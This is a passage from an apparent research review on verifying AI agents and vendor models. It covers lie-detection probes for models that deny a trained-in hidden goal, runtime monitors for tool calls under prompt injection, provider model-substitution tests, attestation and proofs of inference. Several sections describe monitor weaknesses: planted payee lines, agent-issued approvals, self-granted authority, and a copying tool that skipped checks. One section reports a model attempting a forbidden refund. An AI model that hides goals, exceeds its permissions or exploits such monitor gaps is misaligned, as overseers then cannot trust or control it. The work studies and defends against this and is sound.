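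Agreement between methods is stronger evidence if their errors are independent. But a probe, an activation oracle and the written reasoning all come from the same model, and researchers often choose their examples with one of these methods before testing another. For example, a monitor of the written reasoning had already flagged the hidden-goal denials that Hollinsworth and colleagues counted as lies.

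### Which claims a verifier can check

| Claim | Who can check it | Performance in experiments |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has covertly done something its user did not ask for | Anyone with a full trace, or with the weights | AUROC 0.977 from actions alone and 0.987 with a probe, for agents instructed to do so |
| The answer contradicts what the model says when it has no reason to lie | Anyone who can repeat the question | Outsiders can show the contradiction, but a review changed about 25% of labels for whether it was a lie |
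| The model is denying a goal that training gave it | Whoever has the weights, or in many cases the word probabilities | AUROC 0.63 to 0.997 across eight models |
| The model has no hidden goal | Nobody, with high confidence | Unknown |

The third row includes word probabilities because Hollinsworth and colleagues tested them as a simple comparison. They asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and measured how much probability it gave to "No" relative to "Yes". The median AUROC was 0.913, slightly above the probe's 0.908, so grey-box access was about as useful as access to the activations for these models.

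Even a fairly good detector produces mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a lie, and a verifier applies a probe with Apollo's corrected detection rate to 100,000 answers. The probe flags 73 of the 100 lies and 999 of the 99,900 honest answers, so about one alarm in 15 is correct. The alarms can help the verifier decide which answers to investigate, but an alarm is poor evidence that any particular answer is a lie.

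Asking again may not help either, because the errors can have a common cause. One of the eight models steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but behaved normally with customers on the free tier. The probe caught 94% of the model's denials of this goal to business customers, at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model "believes" it has no such goal when it is serving free customers. An auditor with a free account could therefore repeat the question many times, with full access to the activations, and find almost no evidence of the goal.

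## Rule-checking on the action records of tool-using agents

A verifier doesn't need to know the internal state of a bidding agent's model to check whether the agent has paid. Monitors can also check language-model agents, even when the model is closed, because whoever runs the scaffold can log and block the model's tool calls. Several studies have measured how well these monitors work.

### Replaying recorded attacks

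In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on runs that other researchers had recorded, mainly from AgentDojo and STAC. In AgentDojo, agents handle banking, travel, office and Slack tasks, and some runs contain hostile instructions hidden in an e-mail or other text that the agent reads. STAC contains 483 attacks, each made up of tool calls that look harmless individually.

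The team wrote its rules in metric first-order temporal logic. This logic has variables for data such as payees, an operator for the past, and time limits. The formula ◆p means that p is true now or was true at some earlier point, and ◆≤24h p means that this happened within the last 24 hours. The first rule is

□∀a (destructive(a) → ◆approved(a))

so an agent may delete or cancel something only after an approval. Four similar rules cover switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, and operating a device or changing its settings. A script sorted the tool calls into these classes by keywords in the tools' names, and an existing monitor, MonPoly, checked the result. These generic rules ignore the details of a call, so one approval covers everything the agent does afterwards.

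In one STAC attack, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and deletes the record. The monitor raises no alarm because it counts the third call as an approval, even though the agent made that call itself.

On runs by the model GPT-4o, the rules flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks, or 70.1%. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29.3%, with a 95% interval from 22.0% to 37.8%. On STAC, they flagged 347 of the 483 attacks, or 71.8%. Three other monitors flagged the same 347, so the misses come from the rules and the records, not from faulty checking. Results on AgentDojo varied greatly by type of task:

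| AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) cites the 29.3% as an example of the false alarms that generic rules produce. If one run in 1,000 were a successful attack, only about one alarm in 420 would be correct. Kekatos and colleagues recommend such rules only for selecting runs for human review, and reviewers would still have many runs to read.

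The keywords also caused errors. One keyword for approvals, "ack", matched the tool "remove_user_from_slack", so the rules treated removing a user as an approval and raised no more alarms in that run. Fixing this and a similar error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%. Keywords cannot catch harm that lies in the meaning of a text, such as bad advice. On R-Judge, a third collection where such cases are common, the rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones.

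### What the traces leave out

Most of the false alarms occur because AgentDojo's traces contain no approvals. The user sends only one message, which states the task, and has no later chance to approve an action. "No earlier approval" is therefore true of every run, and the first rule amounts to "the agent never does anything destructive". A list of forbidden keywords would give the same verdicts. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that a monitor's value depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express.

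STAC's users sometimes give permission, but they did so before the harmful step in only 3 of the 483 attacks. None of the three collections records real times, so nobody can use them to test a rule that consent must be less than 24 hours old.

The records from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, are better in this respect. The agent has to ask before it changes anything, and in 1,039 of 1,980 runs the user explicitly gave permission before the change. But τ-bench contains no attacks, so it cannot measure detection. The paper proposes that future traces record twelve fields for each event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, data source, approval, session, state before, state after, and trust level.

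The source of the data matters in a rule about payees. Suppose that an agent reads an inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In a harmless run, it pays a supplier whose account number appears in the transaction history. In an attack, it makes the same three calls, but the account number comes from a hostile e-mail. The rule

□∀p (transfer(p) → ◆known_payee(p))

separates the two cases if "known" means that the number has already appeared in account data. On the banking tasks, this rule flagged 24.0% of harmless runs, compared with 44.0% for the generic rule on payments. Detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%.

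The rule is easy to defeat, however. The monitor treated a number as known if it had appeared after a label such as "recipient:", and did not record whether the number had come from a real lookup. When the researchers planted one line in that format with the attacker's number, the monitor cleared 94% of the 403 attacks it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to trust a number only if it came in reply to a lookup the agent had made. The planted line no longer worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. The two versions would therefore have scored equally in a test without the planted line.

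The stronger rule still relies on the bank's records, whatever they contain. Past senders also count as known, so an attacker could presumably become known by sending the victim one cent.

Ferrando (2026) argues in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, as Bollig did for observers in general, that if two histories look the same to a monitor but need different verdicts, no rule language lets it judge both correctly. Ferrando tested this on an agent that is allowed to report on a security incident only after an approval for that incident. With complete records, the monitors blocked all six improper reports and allowed both proper ones. Without the incident's identifier, an approval for incident A let through a report on incident B. When the monitor received only the reporting calls and not the approvals, it blocked both proper reports.

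Leaving events out of a trace can also make earlier events look more recent than they were. If a rule requires an approval within the last six steps, dropping routine diagnostic events can make an old approval appear to meet that limit.

### Stopping a call before it runs

A scaffold can hold a tool call until a monitor has checked it. *AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for writing the monitor's rules, each of which has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to make a payment (the trigger) and the amount exceeds a threshold (the condition), the system asks the user to confirm (the response). The researchers applied the language to agents that run code, control robots or drive cars.

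Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, which is designed for rules about the order of calls. One rule for a shop states that before an agent opens an order, it must have looked up the customer by e-mail, the lookup must have succeeded, and that customer must own the order. Agent-C handles each proposed call as follows:

1. Fetch any facts the rules mention, such as the order's owner, from the shop's database.
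2. Add the call to the trace, and translate the trace and the rules into a logical formula.
3. Ask an automatic solver whether any continuation of this trace satisfies the rules.
4. If so, carry out the call. If not, discard it and have the model try again, up to a fixed number of times.

The database matters because the trace may lack the necessary facts. In one test, a customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund although its instructions forbade it. Agent-C could block the refund by looking up how the customer had paid.

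Step 4 has two versions. With an open-weight model, Agent-C controls decoding, the process of choosing each next token from the model's probabilities, so it can go back to the start of a call and choose differently. Vendors of closed models do not provide the probabilities of all possible tokens, so for these models Agent-C sends the whole prompt again. Both versions enforce the rules, but the second is less efficient. On shop tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, the second version completed 36.5% of tasks within the rules and used about 600 output tokens per call to the system, while the first completed 42.1% and used 359.

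In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) write that Agent-C relies on token-level control of the model, but this is true only of its first version. Their own system, ContrAgent, also checks complete calls. It translates each rule into a small state machine and sends the agent a short explanation when it blocks something.

| System | What it needs from the model | Works through a vendor's interface |
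|---|---|---|
| *AgentSpec* | The proposed call | Yes |
| Agent-C with backtracking | Token probabilities and control of decoding | No |
| Agent-C with repeated prompts | The proposed call, and the ability to ask again | Yes |
| ContrAgent | The proposed call | Yes |

All of them have to sit between the model and its tools. A firm can arrange this if it runs the scaffold itself, but not if the scaffold runs on the vendor's servers.

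### What full conformance means

Kamath and colleagues report that agents with Agent-C followed the rules in 100% of tasks, whether customers were ordinary or tried to make the agent break them. Three open-weight models followed the rules in an average of 82.3% of tasks with AgentSpec and 37.8% with no protection. Agent-C's designers wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison and did not test AgentSpec on the closed models. On airline tasks with the largest open model, however, the agent completed 38.7% of tasks within the rules with AgentSpec, compared with 35.8% with Agent-C.

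The 100% result mainly confirms that the software works as designed. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace complies and Agent-C allows another call, the longer trace also complies. By their definition, a trace complies if some continuation of it could satisfy the rules. Under a rule such as "after opening a file, close it", a trace therefore complies while the file is still open, and the agent may stop before closing it. Agent-C marks such a run as ending in an error, and the theorem that whole runs comply covers only runs that end without an error.

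An agent can follow every rule and still fail its task. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 80.5% of the shop tasks and 43.5% of the airline tasks. Both figures are slightly higher than without Agent-C.

The guarantee also depends on how approvals enter the trace. Kamath and colleagues gave the agents a tool called "action_confirmed", which records that the user has agreed. Each agent apparently calls this tool itself. If so, the trace contains the agent's claim that the user agreed, which could be false.

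Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the database during a check. Zheng, Long and colleagues studied what happens when one does. In one of their cases, an agent tries to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation, but someone changes the record just before the agent's command takes effect. When the researchers forced changes between the check and the write, using a separate check before the write led to unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials. Making the write conditional on an unchanged version number prevented unsafe writes, but blocked 80% of the writes that were still safe. Making it conditional on the facts that matter, such as "validation passed", blocked no safe writes and allowed no unsafe ones.

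That result covers only the conditions someone had written down, and all five additional hazards the team tried got through. With the version check, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes when the model supplied the version number, because a model sometimes wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new version. There were no unsafe writes when the scaffold recorded the number.

### Fewer false alarms with specific rules

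Rules written for a particular task can do much better than the five generic ones. Xiao and colleagues replayed AgentDojo runs from 22 models with ContrAgent. Their rules block an action if its target came from a tool's output, was never mentioned by the user, and is not among the task's legitimate targets. The rules reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. But Xiao and colleagues took the legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a firm would not have for its customers' requests. Most of the remaining attacks involved no harmful tool call, for example when the hostile text only made the agent give a false answer.

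ContrAgent was also tested live on tasks from SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, using a model that could respond when blocked.

| Protection | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| The procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model that judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

### Several monitors on one agent

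One rule language rarely suits every rule. Temporal logic is convenient for rules about order, such as "approval before repair", while an ordinary program is better at searching a report for passwords. Ferrando's system, AgenticRV, connects monitors written in either way to the same agent. It converts events from different frameworks and protocols, including MCP and A2A, into a common format and sends each monitor only the parts it needs. Each monitor can have its own set of verdicts. AgenticRV translates these into "permit", "reject", "inconclusive" or "error", then decides whether to let the call through.

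In a test with 34 scripted tool requests, six of them unsafe, a temporal monitor and a program that checked reports each let two unsafe requests through when used alone. Together they stopped all six and blocked no safe requests. Ferrando chose both the requests and the rules, so the test shows that the monitors can work together, but not how often they would catch real attacks.

Blocking also complicates the verdict "violated", which is final for an ordinary monitor. Suppose an agent requests a repair without approval, the monitor blocks it, and the agent then gets approval and asks again. A monitor for "the agent never requests an unapproved repair" must keep reporting a violation, so a scaffold that acts on this verdict would block the second request too. Ferrando therefore separates attempts from completed actions. The gate checks whether the current request is allowed given the actions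 the agent has completed, while the log keeps the failed attempt.

### When the vendor replaces the model

In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) consider agents that assist military staff. Vendors sell the models and update them on their own schedule, so the armed forces cannot rely on retraining to enforce their rules. But they can control the interface between the agent and the systems it acts on.

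In the study's main example, an agent arranging a casualty evacuation obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and changes the load description to include ammunition. Each call is acceptable alone, but an aircraft with that marking must not carry ammunition across the line. To stop the flight, the monitor has to combine the aircraft's position, the earlier grant of the marking and the text of the load description.

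The team simulated 400 missions with a scripted planner that did not know the rules on sharing medical records. Without a monitor, the planner broke the rules in 77.0% of missions. With a monitor, it never broke them, but the share of missions in which it delivered the casualty's record fell from 100% to 85.0%. In the missions it abandoned, no permitted facility was within reach. The team also tested a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with hostile instructions in its input. The model broke the rules in 6 of 12 missions without the monitor and in none of 12 with it, but 12 missions are too few to show much.

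The researchers then looked for ways around their own monitor. They found three tools that could place a record without passing the location check. For example, the agent could copy a record directly to a forbidden system. The agent could also grant itself the authority to release a record. The team fixed this by logging who granted each authority (one use of the "actor" field) and ignoring any that came from the agent.

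None of this depends on the model's weights, so the rules can stay the same when the vendor replaces the model, though the agent may become less useful. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model on SOPBench, ContrAgent still refused 98% of forbidden tasks, but the agent completed only 68% of permitted ones, down from 90%.

The three ways of testing a monitor support different conclusions:

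| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Offline replay | Which recorded runs a rule would flag, and at which step | What the agent would have done after a block, and whether it would still have finished the task |
| Simulation | How an agent responds to a refusal, and whether it can get around the check | How often such situations occur in use, and anything the simulated world omits |
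| Live enforcement | What this model, these rules and these tools do together | Situations that have not come up, and what the model would do without the monitor |

The live tests above used real models but simulated customers and databases, so they do not show how the systems perform in a working business.

### One run or every run

After a run ends, a monitor can establish whether the agent kept the rules in that run, as far as the trace shows. Xiao and colleagues applied 37 rules to customer-service runs from another benchmark, τ²-bench, leaving out rules that depend on facts in the database. Depending on the type of service, Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts at 25% to 60% of tasks, but never without breaking at least one rule. Usually it broke a minor rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. When that rule was not counted, it completed 19% to 59%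 of tasks in all four attempts with no violation.

A gate in front of the tools can justify a claim about every run if it meets Ferrando's conditions: every action passes through the gate, the gate handles one action at a time and tracks what the agent has already done, it rejects every action that would break the rule, and a rejected action never goes ahead. The proof is an induction like the one for the 500-euro spending limit. The copying tool in the evacuation study violated the first condition.

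The claim applies to the model and the gate together. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the shop's rules in all 17 adversarial tasks with Agent-C, but in only 4 without it. A firm that wants to know how its model behaves should therefore log blocked calls, because completed calls will comply with the rules whatever the model tries to do.

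## What outsiders can establish about closed vendor agents

A firm that runs its own scaffold can log and block its agent's tool calls, but the model behind those calls is usually on a vendor's servers. The firm knows only what the interface returns and what the vendor has published about the model. It can use this information to try to determine whether the vendor is running the model it sells, and whether that model has changed since the firm tested it.

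### What the interface returns

Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's current documentation on reasoning, covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2. A firm that calls such a model receives its answer, its tool calls, a count of the tokens used, and blocks of reasoning. The readable text in those blocks is a summary written by a different model, and on the newest models it is empty unless the firm asks for it. The full reasoning is included only in encrypted form, so that the firm can send it back with the next request. No setting returns the raw text, and on several models Anthropic may refuse a request that tries to get the model to reveal its reasoning in the answer. The firm pays for every token of the full reasoning but sees at most a summary, so it cannot check the bill against the text.

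These limits rule out some of the methods that worked best in experiments. A judge that read a model's full reasoning was the best detector of implanted false denials, but a customer's judge would have only a summary of that reasoning. Prefilling often got models to disclose a secret, but every Claude model since version 4.6 rejects it. The newest Claude models also reject any change to the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words.

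OpenAI's interface is similar. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says that users see only summaries of the reasoning, for safety reasons. According to *websocket events*, a page in OpenAI's programming reference, a developer can request log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to candidate tokens) and an encrypted copy of the reasoning. When the interface compacts a long conversation to save space, OpenAI also encrypts the compacted version it returns, so the developer cannot read what the model will retain.

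Log probabilities are the most informative of these outputs for a verifier, but many providers withhold them. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared eleven providers in March 2025 and found that OpenAI returned up to 20 log probabilities per token, while Anthropic returned none.

Agents from other companies may show even less. The introduction to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol* lists letting agents work together without exposing their internal state, memory or tools as one of its aims. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* justifies this as a way to protect data privacy and intellectual property. Suppose a firm's purchasing agent asks a supplier's agent for a quote. The purchasing agent sees the card listing the other agent's skills, the messages and the price, but not which model wrote the quote or whether the supplier's agent has stored the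 buyer's price limit for next time. Repeating the question is a poor test because an agent with a memory may answer differently the second time. The buyer can still check whether the goods arrive at the price quoted.

### Testing which model answers

A provider can save money by answering with a smaller model than the one it sells, or with a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting such changes as a two-sample problem. The tester collects answers from the provider and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution.

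Suppose the tester asks each of them four times to name a colour. The trusted copy answers blue, blue, blue, red, and the provider answers blue, red, red, red. Count a pair of answers as 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Among the trusted answers, 3 of the 6 pairs match, an average of 0.5, and the same is true of the provider's answers. Between the two sets, 6 of the 16 pairs match, an average of 0.375. The test statistic adds the two averages within the sets and subtracts twice the average between them:

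0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25

To see whether 0.25 is unusual, the tester shuffles the eight answers and divides them into two groups of four again. There are 70 ways to do this, and 34 of them give 0.25 or more, so the difference could easily be chance. If the trusted copy had always answered blue and the provider always red, the statistic would be 2, which only 2 of the 70 divisions reach. That probability, 0.03, is low enough to reject the idea that the models are the same at the usual 5% level.

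Real answers are longer, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected quantised or watermarked copies with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much weaker when the only change was storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32. In summer 2024, Gao's team tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven did not match the weights Meta had published. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed any optimisation that would change the answers. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

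Cai and colleagues then tried to defeat this and other tests. A classifier that could tell different models' texts apart about 98% of the time did no better than guessing, at about 50%, when it had to separate a model from its own quantised copy. Asking the model what it is helps little, because models rarely state their own size correctly and a hidden instruction can make a model give another model's name. Comparing answers word for word also fails, because it would flag even honest providers. With all randomness switched off, none of 100 answers from commercial providers exactly matched those the same model gave on the team's own machines.

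These are the detection rates in tests where the researchers knew the truth:

| Test | Substitution | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing, in Gao and colleagues | Quantised or watermarked copy, all requests | 77.4% (median) | 5%, set in advance |
| The same, in Cai and colleagues | Quantised copy, 20% of requests | About 5% | 5%, set in advance |
| The same, in Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models* | Three swaps, such as a small open model in place of GPT-5 | 81.3% | 4.7% |
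| LLMmap, which matches answers to a library of known models, in Zhang and colleagues | The same three swaps | 95.0% | 3.0% |
| Knowledge-boundary fingerprints, in *KBF* (2026) | 155 economically relevant swaps | 100% | 0 of 16 |

The second row is the most worrying because a provider that sends one request in five to the cheaper copy is as likely to fail the test as an honest provider. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) was designed to detect such providers. For each prompt, the tester draws one answer from the provider and, as *DiFR* (2025) explains, typically 100 from a trusted copy. The tester then ranks the provider's answer among them by the probabilities the trusted copy assigns. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The prompts should look like ordinary traffic, because a provider that recognises a test can answer it with the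 genuine model and use the cheaper copy for everything else. But the method needs the weights of the trusted copy, so nobody outside the vendor can use it on a closed model.

KBF needs only an official interface to compare with, and its result is impressive. However, 16 honest endpoints is a small sample. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 17%, a test of 16 honest endpoints would produce no false alarms about one time in twenty.

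### Resellers of closed models

Zhang and colleagues applied such tests to shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the vendors do not sell. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested eight models at each of three services in detail. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, LLMmap matched the answers to a different model from the one advertised. Two of the services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers looked most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

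Some of the 11 may be errors. One service's GPT-5-mini looked like the larger GPT-5, and another's GPT-4o-mini looked like GPT-4o, but substituting a larger model would be unlikely to save a seller money. Zhang and colleagues call a match evidence of substitution, not proof, and do not claim to know what the sellers intended.

Their results also show that a reseller's model can pass the identity test and still perform much worse. All three resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real one in LLMmap, two of them about as closely as Google's own interface did. But accuracy on a set of medical exam questions was 83.8% through Google's interface and about 37% through each reseller. The cause is unknown, but it could be a different setting, a smaller reasoning allowance, or a substitute model that LLMmap cannot tell from the real one. A firm that relied on medical answers would want to know about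 the lower accuracy whatever the cause, so it should also test the model on its own tasks.

The reverse happens too. Through one reseller, GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B. When the team tested that model directly, it scored 42.9% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 44.6% for the real GPT-4o-mini. On competition mathematics it scored 3.3%, compared with 14.4%. A customer who checked only the science questions would have missed the difference.

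### Changes without notice

All these tests compare a provider with a trusted source, and for a closed model the only source is the vendor. A customer who doubts the vendor can at best compare the model's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to do this. They sent the letter "x" to an endpoint every hour and asked for a single token with its log probabilities. The values fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because servers process requests in varying batches and on different chips. So the team averaged each token's log probability over 24 requests, did the same for the next 24, and computed

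S = average over tokens of |first mean − second mean|

The researchers reported a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes among 189 endpoints. All but three affected models with open weights, and none were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two said they could not share details, and two did not reply. Hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

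*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that needs only the model's output tokens. It searches for prompts where two tokens tie for the highest probability. At temperature zero, a model picks the most likely token, so most prompts always produce the same first token. At a tie, small numerical errors determine which of the two appears, so the output varies. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, after which only one of them appears. If both are equally likely to appear, an unchanged model gives the same token three times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 1/4. With five such prompts, it does so on all five only about once in 1,000 checks.

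The team monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for Mistral-7B to a different model, Ministral-3-14B.

Neither method is much use on the closed models that most agents rely on. The tie method failed on two endpoints because their interface hid the model's reasoning, including the first token it produced. The newest Claude models also hide their reasoning, and they don't accept a temperature of zero.

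The vendor can also change the scaffold without changing the weights. In April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had found no problem. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. Changes can also be accidental and affect only some customers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault in August 2025 that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with the wrong configuration. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. A customer who sent 100 test requests at the start had a 45% chance of missing the fault.

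Anthropic published both accounts itself. Without such an account, a customer does not know when its earlier test results stop applying. Suppose a firm runs 100 tests a day for 30 days and sees no failures, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 0.1%. If the vendor replaced the model after day 25, only 500 of the 3,000 runs tested the current model, and the bound is 0.6%. If the vendor replaced it on day 31, none of the runs tested the current model. The new model may well behave like the old one, since most updates are small, but the tests do not show this, so the firm has to rely on an assumption about the vendor's engineering.

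### What developers disclose

A customer who cannot test something about an agent can check what the developer has published about it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* looked for 45 kinds of information about each of 30 agents, as of the end of 2025. It used public material and corrections from the companies, and involved no testing. It found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The gaps were concentrated in safety, where 135 of 240 entries had no public information.

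Only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Many developers presumably rely on evaluations of the underlying model, but these do not cover the scaffold, tools or permissions the developer added. Nearly all the agents depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, so most agent developers are themselves customers of a closed vendor and could not disclose the model's internals.

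The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry. Of the companies, 23% responded in some form, and four provided substantive comments. An empty entry shows only that nobody published the information. The company may have run an evaluation and kept it private, but a customer cannot tell.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some chips can prove what software they are running without showing it to anyone. This is attestation, and for a model it works roughly as follows:

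1. The provider loads the model and the software that serves it into a protected area of the processor, designed so that even the owner of the machine cannot read or alter what is inside.
2. The system computes a hash of what it has loaded. A hash is a short number that in practice changes whenever any part of the program or weights does.
3. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that traces back to its manufacturer.
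4. The customer checks the signature, compares the hash with the expected one, and sends requests over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

Cai and colleagues measured how much this slows Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100, a chip that supports it. With 64 requests at a time, the server produced 943 tokens a second instead of 971, a loss of 3%. With a single request the loss was 15%. The 3% figure is more relevant to a busy provider. The customer now has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider's honesty.

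The customer also needs to know which hash to expect. A vendor can publish the hash of a closed model without revealing the weights, but the customer learns nothing from the hash alone. If an auditor has tested the model with that hash, the customer can confirm that the tested model is the one answering. An unannounced update would change the hash, so the customer would know when the test results no longer applied. Cai and colleagues add that the serving software should be open to inspection, because otherwise it could load the right weights and secretly forward requests to another model.

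The hash covers only what is in the protected area, so if the system prompt is outside that area, a change like the one to Claude Code would not alter the hash.

### Proofs that a committed model produced an answer

Cryptography can do a similar job without special chips. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it, in this case the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) builds such a proof layer by layer:

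1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights. Like a hash, it fixes them without revealing them.
2. The provider runs the model on the customer's input and publishes a hash of the values between each pair of layers.
3. For each layer, the provider generates a proof that the committed weights turn the values before the layer into the values after it.
4. The customer compares the commitment with the one for the announced model, then checks that every layer's proof is valid and that the layers join up.

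Checking such a calculation can be faster than repeating it, as a simpler case shows. Someone can check a claim that two large matrices A and B multiply to C by picking a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. If each matrix has n rows and columns, this takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing the product in the ordinary way takes n³. A wrong C will almost never pass if the entries of r are drawn from a large enough range. Proof systems for neural networks use more elaborate checks of this kind, on numbers that stay hidden.

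The provider does all the heavy computation, and *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) still describes generating the proof as the bottleneck. The process used to be far slower. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes for one prediction by a small image classifier. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured a newer system, zkLLM, on a 7-billion-parameter language model. It also proposes a method that needs less computation, in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals only those along one path through the network.

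| Method | Model | Provider's cost | Customer's cost | What the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | Llama 3 8B | 3% to 15% fewer tokens a second | Checking a signature and a hash | The chip's manufacturer |
| Zero-knowledge proof (zkLLM) | Llama 2 7B | 388 seconds per run | 2.36 seconds, for a 183 kB proof | The cryptography |
| Revealing one path | Compared with zkLLM on Llama 2 7B | About 6 milliseconds | 12 milliseconds, for a proof of at least 1.7 MB | That another model's values would be recognisably different |

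If an agent calls a 7-billion-parameter model 50 times during a task, generating the proofs one after another with zkLLM would take more than five hours. The largest current models have trillions of parameters. The third method is fast enough for everyday use, but its guarantee depends on an assumption about how models differ, which a determined cheat might get around. For now, trusted hardware looks like the only practical option for large models, and it depends on vendors agreeing to offer it.

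*zkLLMPoT* (2026) also extends the proofs to training, covering models from 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. The developer commits to the released weights once and can reuse that commitment in later audits. The reported times are sums of separate measurements of each operation on artificial data, so the time needed for a complete proof of a real training run is not yet known.

Attestation and proofs of inference establish which program ran and on which input, but not that the program behaves well. A model with a hidden goal can be hashed and attested like any other, and an attested agent can still follow a hostile instruction in a web page. The bidder whose code defaults on anything above 1,000 euros could attach a valid proof to every default. But a matching hash does show that the program running is the one that was examined, which a Type 1 proof requires.

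## Outside assessments given deeper access

Attestation can establish which model is running, but someone still has to examine that model. If it is closed, outsiders need the vendor to give them access. A few vendors have done so, and their terms determined what the outsiders could find and publish.

### The case for more than queries

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than the ability to send inputs and read outputs. To black-, grey- and white-box access they add "outside-the-box" access, which means information about how a developer built, tested and deployed a system. An auditor can have this information without touching the model. They list the following benefits:

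| Access | What an auditor can do | What this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Search for inputs that make the model fail, guided by how small changes affect the output | Faster attacks, including strings of gibberish that nobody would think of typing |
| Activations | Alter the intermediate values directly, or look for a concept in them | A way to reach failures with obscure triggers, and evidence of what the model knows |
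| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on a few examples | Harmful abilities that safety training had only hidden |
| Code and documentation | Reuse the developer's own set-up | Weeks saved on rebuilding it |
| Training methods and data | Look for shortcuts and for biased or poisoned examples | The source of a fault |
| Internal test results | Choose tests that the developer has not run | Less duplicated work |
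| Deployment details | Study input and output filters separately from the model | A better idea of how the system will affect people in use |

Casper and colleagues also point out that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box, as the combination lock illustrates. They hope that understanding a model's computation could provide evidence that a failure does not exist. Their example is a model that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect examples of its answers, but one with access to activations can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier does no better than chance, the model probably lacks the information about the user's politics that it would need to adapt its answers.

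This reasoning is sound, but the test would rarely clear a capable model, because such a model almost certainly registers a user's politics if the user mentions them. A poor classifier can also fail to detect information that the model has registered.

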